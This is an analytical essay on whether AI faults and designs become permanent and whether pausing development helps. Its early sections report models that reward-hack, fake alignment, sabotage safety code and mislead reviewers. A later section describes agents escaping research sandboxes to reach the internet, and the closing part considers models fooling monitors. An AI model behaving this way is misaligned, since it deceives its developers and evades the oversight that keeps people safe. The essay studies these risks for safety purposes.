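The main evidence is a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful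 goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to a broad one emergent misalignment.

After ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was fixed.

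*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes three other remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, which the researchers call inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. A likely explanation is that pretraining text links cheating with bad character, so a model that learns to cheat against its instructions also learns to act like someone of bad character in general, and this happens less when the instructions allow the cheating.

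*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic study, found that standard safety training could fail to remove hidden misbehaviour that researchers had planted in a model.

MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model how to cheat and picked tasks that allowed it, so their study shows that misalignment can spread in this way during realistic training, but not how often it does. Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the British government's AI Security Institute, trained open models from two families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat consistently but showed little wider misalignment, so the experiment was a weak test of whether inoculation prompting helps.

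Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both the spread from cheating to broader misalignment and the remedy, an inoculation prompt, in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained an open model with 70 billion parameters on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. On a score averaging ten measures of misalignment, the models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five training runs, while those that had also received an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

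Jose and Stastny then tried to protect a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. This worked very well in direct tests, where the model spoke favourably of reward hacking and kept doing so when the researchers argued with it. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, and all four scores were higher than the five earlier ones. If the documents made no difference, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 126.

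This may be the more worrying result for anyone who hopes to repair faults later, because the repair had succeeded by every direct test of the model's beliefs. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association in a model but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested one model at one scale, and most inoculation prompts still worked on it afterwards.

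These experiments show that a fault can survive an attempt to train it away. Such a fault isn't necessarily permanent, because the developer can delete the model and go back to a copy saved before the fault appeared. But the developer has to know roughly when the fault began, and loses any training done after the copy was saved. The most training is therefore lost when a fault begins in pretraining and goes unnoticed until release.

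### Faults that pass to the next model

Deleting a model doesn't help if its successors already have the same fault. Developers use existing models to write training data, grade answers and program the software that trains new ones, and any of these could pass the fault on.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) showed that one model can pass traits to another through training data that seems unrelated to those traits. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. In one experiment, where the teacher was told to love owls, students chose the owl as their favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even when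 the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model, or from base models that had started with the same internal numbers. A toy model with two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, shows why. Its answers to number puzzles depend on *a* + *b*, and its preference for owls depends on *a*. Both numbers start at 0. Giving the teacher a preference for owls raises its *a* to 1, which also changes its puzzle answers from 0 to 1. The student trains only on those answers, which adjusts its *a* and *b* equally until they add up to 1. It ends with *a* = 0.5 and so acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls. A student with a different base model might compute its puzzle answers from *b* and a third number, *c*, so it could learn the same answers without any change in *a*.

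Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for real models, which have billions of internal numbers. If the student and teacher start out identical, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher's answers, on any subject, can't move the student away from the teacher overall.

The effect may be fragile in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in the open models tested, the effect depended on LoRA, a low-compute training method that adds a small set of adjustable numbers and leaves the original ones fixed. It vanished when the researchers trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions: one student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. The original experiments worked most reliably on OpenAI's models,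 which Nief and colleagues couldn't examine because OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains customers' versions.

This particular danger is also limited because it requires a shared base model. A company that pretrains a new model from scratch would probably avoid it, but one that makes several products from the same base model would still face it.

Faults could also pass through ordinary research work, a lot of which AI now does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a fault in those models could also affect the rating.

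METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the multiple is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

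According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If that estimate is taken literally and the pace has doubled, AI accounts for about 40% of current progress (0.8 out of 2).

The estimate has several weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave the polls little weight because people answered carelessly and one person's speed isn't the same as the company's. Readers also have to trust METR more than they should, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic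 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said that publishing the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

People still do much of the work that could stop a fault from spreading. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. How much this matters depends on who checks each new model. If a developer's checks catch an inherited fault 40% of the time in each generation, the chance that it survives five generations is

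0.6⁵ ≈ 8%.

If a faulty model helps to write the checks and the catch rate falls to 5%, the chance that a fault gets through five rounds of checks is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Most faults should disappear over time, but those that weaken the process for finding faults are the most likely to become permanent. The sabotage in Anthropic's experiment was of this kind because it targeted code for safety research.

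Developers may also notice a problem too late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, so the models could have spent more than three months helping to build their successors. The 14-day waiting period that Anthropic has since adopted would have covered only a small part of that time.

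In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

Experiments have shown that a trait can pass between related models, and AI's growing role in building AI is reasonably well measured. It is still conjecture that a serious fault would persist through several generations of frontier models despite their developers' efforts, and none of these studies followed a fault for that long.

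### Using AI to repair AI

AI systems that might pass on faults can also help remove them. The best evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten faults to fix in small open models of roughly two to seven billion parameters. The faults included deception, reward hacking, power seeking, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

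For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature and proposed a training method. A monitor checked the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see and build on one another's results. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

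The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour the new method closed. It combined three to five tests by multiplying the results and taking a root, so a method couldn't score well by improving on some tests and neglecting another. If a method closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 40%, but this score would be zero. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

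The agents reduced all ten faults. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers submitted ideas. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers had at most eight hours and no chance to revise, while the agents' best method came from around 150 attempts. But an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher, so the number of attempts is a real advantage of automation.

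The repairs were partial. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap, which reduced the fault but did not correct it.

In another experiment relevant to whether faults must pass from model to model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% of the version that Anthropic released. This suggests that a weaker model can help to align a stronger one, at least if the two are close in ability. However, Sonnet 5 was working to improve the score on the same kind of audit that the researchers used to judge the result, so the 65% may overstate how well the repair worked.

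All these repairs depended on a good test for the fault. The researchers chose faults that people already knew how to measure, and they didn't study whether the repairs would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where Anthropic's 2025 study found new misalignment. They also expect repair to slow down for faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each attempt would take much longer to test. Capabilities might then improve faster than anyone could correct the faults that came with them.

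Monitoring found that the agents had cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed, or 2.4%. Usually the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The researchers excluded all 39, and none of the methods they reported came from cheating. However, the count includes only detected cheating, and Opus 4.8 did both the research and the final checking, so it may have missed some cheating for the same reasons it cheated.

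Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could also produce convincing results with critical, systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems can spot. Developers would then wrongly believe that the next model is safe, whereas people would know if automated researchers had failed to solve alignment. The argument applies even if the automated researchers are honest. It is strongest where no benchmark can settle whether an answer is right, and Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such work.

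Well-understood faults in current models look at least partly correctable with little effort. The argument that faults could become permanent in models now depends mostly on those that nobody has learned to measure.

### Designs that become too common to replace

Even if engineers know how to fix a fault, people may not adopt the better version. Many technologies have increasing returns, meaning they become more valuable as more people use them, because engineers gain experience, suppliers make compatible parts, and new employees already know the system.

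A simple model shows how this can make a poor choice permanent. Design A is worth 10 to a user and design B is worth 12, and each design is worth 1 more for every person already using it. If neither had any users yet, everyone would choose B. But if three people have already adopted A, perhaps because it was available sooner, A is worth 13 to the fourth person and B only 12. The fourth chooses A, which makes it worth 14 to the fifth, and so on. B never gets a user, though it is the better design. If A had only one early user, the next person would have chosen B.

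Once 100 people use A, each benefits from 99 others, so A is worth 109 to each of them. If they all moved to B, it would be worth 111 to each, but someone who moved alone would get only 12. Nobody therefore has a reason to move first, even though everyone would gain if they all moved. A government could break this lock-in by paying or ordering 49 of them to move. B would then be worth 61 to the next person and A only 60, so the rest would follow without being paid or ordered to.

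The economist Robin Cowan applied this theory to nuclear power in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary "light" water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. In Cowan's account, they dominate largely because the US Navy, which needed a compact reactor soon, chose light water for its submarines in the early 1950s. When the United States then wanted a civilian nuclear power station quickly, light water was its most developed design, and the station that opened at Shippingport in 1957 grew out of the naval programme. American support helped the design spread in Europe, and in the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at low fixed prices to win orders. By the time rival designs cooled by gas or using heavy water were ready to compete, engineers had years of experience with light water.

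The Navy's ships correspond to the three early users of A. The Navy had a good reason to choose light water, because its ships needed compact reactors, but compactness matters much less in a power station on land. Cowan reports that many people considered light water inferior for generating electricity. That judgement is hard to test because the rival designs never received the same investment, which might have revealed problems in them too. The lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada kept its heavy-water reactors and Britain used gas-cooled ones for decades.

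AI could follow the same path. The first large customers for AI agents want software written quickly, so developers refine designs that act independently and finish long tasks. Companies then build chips and programming tools for those designs, and employees learn to work with them. A safer design, such as LawZero's predictor, might be worth 12 in this model and still lose to one worth 10 with a hundred users. Developers who wanted a safer kind of AGI would have to promote it before the market settled, or rely on governments to switch enough users to it at once.

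The short history of AI gives some reason to doubt that early technical choices are permanent. Language researchers had built their work around recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, but most of them switched to the transformer within a few years of its invention in 2017. The switch greatly improved performance and required them to abandon little investment. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so a switch that required different hardware would cost far more. A switch that required only different software might become cheaper as AI agents took over the rewriting.

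Institutions can have increasing returns too. If companies build their contracts, staff and legal advice around voluntary safety rules, each additional company finds it easier to adopt the same rules and harder to support a law that would replace them. So far, though, AI safety commitments have been too easy to abandon. Locking in good rules would have been useful when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because it decided that keeping the pledge would put it at too great a disadvantage to its rivals.

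There is good historical evidence from other technologies that widespread use can lock in a design, although people disagree about how bad the winning designs were. Applying this evidence to AGI is an argument by analogy.

### Changes that nobody can undo

Some changes are irreversible because no one has the power to reverse them. The plainest case is a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download, as with DeepSeek's V3.2. If 10,000 people have a copy and each has a 99.9% chance of deleting it on request, the chance that every copy disappears is

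0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005%,

or about one in 22,000. A thief who wanted to misuse the model wouldn't delete it at all. This kind of lock-in needs no experiment to demonstrate it.

Copies of a released model are permanent, but the harm they can do may shrink. A model that finds weaknesses in software becomes less dangerous once people have fixed those weaknesses. Defences against a model that helps someone make a new pathogen are much harder to build, so the harm from releasing the wrong model depends heavily on what that model can do.

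Methods for building AGI are also hard to withdraw once they have spread. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) considers a future in which a very large number of people can build an unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She thinks this is especially likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build. A careful developer in that world could correct every fault in its own system and still be unable to withdraw the methods others were using. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, but it follows fairly directly if safe AGI is much harder to build and the methods for building unsafe AGI spread.

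Control over the world might also become permanent. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could end the present system, in which no government stands above the others, and put itself above them. If the superintelligence escaped its makers' control, it might take that position instead. In either case, no one else would have enough power to correct the result.

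In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

One argument that early failures could become permanent starts from why powerful institutions have always changed or fallen. Rulers die, and their successors want different things. Officials misunderstand or disobey orders. Rebels and foreign enemies overthrow governments. An institution run by AGI could avoid each of these. It could store a digital mind that understood its founders' wishes and consult an exact copy whenever those wishes needed interpreting. It could staff its police, army and civil service with AI systems loyal to the same goals. If it already dominated the world, it would have no strong foreign enemies.

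Stored information decays, but error correction can slow the loss almost without limit. If an institution keeps three copies, each with a 1% chance of damage in a given year, and compares them annually to restore whatever the majority agree on, the chance that most of them are damaged in the same year is about 0.03%. With 11 copies it is less than one in two billion, so the chance of losing the original over a million years would be under 0.05%. These figures assume that each copy is damaged independently. A flaw in the comparison software could corrupt all the copies together, so a real institution would need several independent systems and would have to guard against whoever maintained them.

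An institution could rely on AGI to preserve its founders' goals for a million years only if the AGI kept pursuing those goals. Developers can't yet ensure this even for one model during one training run. This form of lock-in would therefore be a danger mainly if alignment research succeeded and the wrong people used it. A misaligned superintelligence might preserve its own goals in the same way, but only if it could align its successors with those goals.

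Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely. Someone would first have to gain enough power to stop all serious opposition, and would also have to want to fix goals in advance instead of leaving later generations free to change their minds. Nobody can test the claim before AGI exists, and no human institution has lasted even a hundredth as long as the shortest period they discuss. The claim remains a conjecture, but its technical steps mostly extend things computers already do, such as making exact copies and correcting errors in them.

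## Whether extra time makes AGI safer

Some faults are hard to reverse, so developers have a reason to find them before building further, which takes time. But people whom AGI might have saved will die in the meantime. Whether a delay is worth it depends largely on how fast safety improves.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) analyses this trade-off in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will soon die without the operation. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them and reverse ageing.

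He counts the expected years of life of people now alive. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. If it succeeds, he assumes, everyone's yearly risk of death will fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and stay there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it is better than never launching as long as

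(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or x is below about 97%.

This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The comparison also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower.

### How long to wait

An illustration with invented numbers shows how waiting can help or hurt. Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 20% and falls by a fifth with each year of delay, while 1% of people die each year from other causes. A person's chance of living to benefit after t years is then

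(1 − 0.2 × 0.8ᵗ) × 0.99ᵗ.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the risk falls by only 2% a year.

| Years of delay | Risk falls by a fifth a year | Risk falls by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 83% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 87% | 79% |
| 7 | 89% | 77% |
| 10 | 88% | 76% |
| 20 | 82% | 71% |

If safety work progresses quickly, the chance of survival is highest after a delay of seven years. After that, so little risk remains that another year of safety work saves fewer people than die while waiting. If progress is slow, even the first year of delay loses more lives than it saves. Delay breaks even when the risk falls by about 4% a year.

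Bostrom does a similar calculation with expected years of life. Let p₀ be the initial risk, r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The best delay is

(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The formula gives these delays.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
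|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | none |
| 5% | none | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The delay is short when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and also when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. Long delays make sense only in between, and only if the initial risk is high. (If the risk is close to 100% and hardly falls at all, the best choice is never to launch.)

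Some of these answers change greatly under different assumptions. For a 50% risk that falls by 2% a year, the best delay in the table is zero. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the distant centuries of life matter less and the best delay becomes almost 22 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good as life now, the best delay is zero again.

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It applies an average of 40 remaining years of life to everyone, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With 0.8% in the formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a fifth each year rises from 3.2 years to about eight.

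### Why Bostrom would pause late

In the formula, safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to improve much faster once developers have an AGI ready to deploy, because researchers could then study the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years as the easier problems run out, and very little progress after that.

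He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Hurrying before that stage can make sense because it brings the most productive period of safety work closer. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts between a few months and a few years.

He adds that developers should base the length of the pause on test results. In his model, the risk at the start of the pause is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and a system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk. By the first test, safety work has reduced each of these risks by a fifth, so the average is 40%. Passing lowers the average to 24%, and failing raises it to 64%. Developers can therefore launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which a fixed launch date wouldn't allow.

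The weakest part of the advice is its assumption that a system does no harm until it is launched. The attack on Hugging Face contradicts this. A company that hurried to AGI and then paused would have a dangerous system on its computers throughout the pause, and might lose control of it or have it stolen. Bostrom acknowledges that a launch may be gradual but expects the same trade-offs to apply.

A late pause also requires a lead over competitors. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months, so a pause of a year or two would require an agreement with rivals.

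### When future generations count

All these results count only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but notes that his 2003 paper showed that very long delays could be best if those interests count and delay reduces the risk of extinction.

Measuring humanity's chance of survival instead of one person's can make the best delay much longer. In the earlier illustration, this means replacing the 1% of people who die each year with a yearly chance that humanity dies out from some other cause, say 0.1%. If the risk from AGI falls by a fifth a year, the best delay rises from seven years to 17. If it falls by only 2% a year, the best delay rises from zero to about 70 years. That raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 89%, but most people now alive would die before the launch.

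People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them can't wait long, so they have less reason to wait than someone young and healthy. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch.

### What piles up during a pause

A pause could also make later progress more dangerous. In 2023 Nora Belrose, a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued that a pause would probably backfire, partly because computing power and ideas would keep accumulating while developers weren't allowed to use them. Researchers call this accumulation an overhang. Sam Altman gave a similar reason that year for preferring that the transition to AGI start early and proceed gradually.

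Suppose that better chips and algorithms triple the effective computing power available for training each year. Without a pause, developers might release a model three times as large every year, and people would have a year to learn from each. After a three-year pause, developers could jump to a model 27 times as large. Bostrom lists this danger among many ways a pause could go wrong. In an extreme case, the pause would last until people could build dangerous models on home computers, and nobody could enforce it after that.

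One reply is to lift the pause gradually. If a regulator first allowed models three times as large, then nine times, and so on, people could still learn from each step. This works only if the regulator can resist companies that already own enough chips for the largest jump. MIRI's draft treaty would prevent much of this accumulation by restricting chips and research as well as training, though these controls are much harder to enforce than a limit on training alone. A long pause might also slow the growth of computing power by itself, because chip companies would have fewer customers for their most advanced chips.

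The objection is weak against short delays. At a threefold increase a year, six weeks add only about 14% to the available computing power.

Belrose also argued that alignment researchers need to work with increasingly capable models. That is a good reason not to stop too early, and it fits with Bostrom's preference for a late pause. But it doesn't justify building the next model before anyone has properly studied the present one.

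### OpenAI's pauses

The pauses of 2026 were much shorter than those in Bostrom's tables. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed failures to contain its models. Right after the July attack on Hugging Face, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided case by case what else could resume.

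The two-week pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI announced on 18 August applied to its latest models intended for release. OpenAI cited the attack and early evidence that its Astra model might have "Critical" cyberattack abilities under the company's safety framework. It continued smaller training runs and tests, as well as Astra work that already met its new security standards, but many other Astra projects were still on hold at the time of the announcement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* notes that safety and alignment work would be the first to move to the more secure systems.

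OpenAI used the time to isolate code written by models, tighten network controls so that one breach wouldn't be enough to reach the internet, and remove shared services that an agent might exploit. It published an estimate of the cost of the new monitoring, but no measurement of how much safer its research had become.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, so the August work had left at least one gap. OpenAI responded with a wider pause that covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, from the Russian news site The Insider, also links the pause to reports that agents collecting data from American government websites had gone beyond their tasks.

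The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it ended that pause on 1 October, after 11 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but this is probably a misprint for 20 September, which is 11 days before training resumed. OpenAI separately held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

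OpenAI kept using some agents, including teams of them that it had try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own configuration that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. It also barred internet access during frontier training.

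One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw. The pause therefore made some people outside OpenAI safer too.

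This is better evidence of progress than OpenAI gave in August, because the agents demonstrated real escape routes, which the company then closed. But OpenAI hasn't said how often agents escaped before and after the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified this.

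### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay as saying that no incident prompted the decision. The delay's main purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

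*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points out that the delay doesn't affect the availability of existing models. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical blog Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic released two new versions of its models on 9 November. Anthropic has also held some newer models back from general release until its classifiers, which detect misuse, improve. In an earlier and longer delay, it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei said this had probably lost the company much of its lead of several months.

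Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing some outside software with its own. It is also improving its training data and checking whether new algorithms would make models harder to monitor.

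Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is the only large figure for work completed, but it doesn't show how serious the issues were, how many remain, or how many Anthropic fixed because of the delay. Better security also makes theft less likely but doesn't make a model better aligned.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to the next stage. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Tech Trenches complains that only Anthropic knows the original date, but finds some confirmation in Anthropic's share prospectus. The prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

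Separately, Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help build better ones. According to Tech Trenches, work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. Some research can help with both safety and capability, so the exemption could be large. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment, and no results from it have appeared.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait almost absurdly short. He imagines six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Waiting up to 14 days for each would add at most 84 days.

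### Whether weeks are enough

Anthropic's six-week delay is a serious commercial sacrifice. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead.

The gain in safety could still be small. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20%, and the delay postpones AGI by the full six weeks. If the risk falls by a fifth a year, six weeks reduce it by about half a percentage point, which saves an expected 40 million or so of the eight billion people now alive. About seven million people die in six weeks, so the delay is worthwhile even if AGI would have saved all of them. If the risk falls by only a fiftieth a year, the delay saves fewer than four million people in expectation and may cause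 more deaths than it prevents.

Neither company has published a measurement showing which rate is closer to the truth. OpenAI could repeat its escape tests with equally capable agents and report how many escaped each time. Anthropic could train two small models, one on its old data and one on the improved data, and give both the same alignment tests.

Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk and that the right choices could make it very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (2026)*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping on safety research. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, because the American lead is far shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary. If China seemed determined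 to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

They disagree mainly about how fast safety can improve. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a fifth each year, it would still be about 13% after two years and would take more than 13 years to reach 1%. To reach 1% in two years, the risk would have to fall by nearly 80% a year. Progress that fast is conceivable if studying a finished AGI helps as much as Bostrom expects, but the pauses of 2026 provide no evidence of it.

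## Whether safeguards inside development hold

A developer that has paused a training run needs a way to decide when to resume it. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring staff to explain in writing why a run is safe enough to continue. Older industries call such an explanation a safety case. Safety cases could make developers careful not only at release but also before it, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the company that writes the case usually also decides whether it is good enough.

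### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of a claim about risk, arguments for the claim, evidence for the arguments, and the setting in which they apply. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explained how AI developers could use them in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, and later international reports took their definition of a safety case partly from this paper. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise. The developer therefore has to explain why a model that passes its tests is unlikely to do serious harm, even if those tests are the best available.

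With invented numbers, a short case for starting a reinforcement learning run might look like this.

- **Claim.** The chance that the model does serious harm outside the company during the run is below one in 10,000.
- **Setting.** The run lasts at most six weeks and uses 200,000 programming tasks, on computers without live internet access. If the company extends the run or adds other kinds of task, the case no longer applies.
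- **The model probably won't try to break out.** Reviewers checked 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and found none that rewarded cheating. From this and from earlier runs, the safety team puts the chance of a serious attempt at 20% or less.
- **An attempt would probably fail.** The company's strongest model tried 300 times to escape and never succeeded.
- **Staff would stop an attempt that got through.** Monitors caught all 100 attacks that testers planted.

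If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. That gives at most 1% for an escape and 3% for an attack that the monitors miss. The estimate for the whole run is then

0.2 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.00006,

or about one in 17,000, which is within the limit.

Writing the case out also helps a reviewer find its weak points. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, but a model clever enough to escape may also be clever enough to fool the monitors. If every escape went unnoticed, the risk would be 0.2 × 0.01, or one in 500, which is 20 times the limit. The 20% is a judgement not based on any trials. By the same 3/n rule, up to 200 of the 200,000 tasks (0.1%) could still reward cheating.

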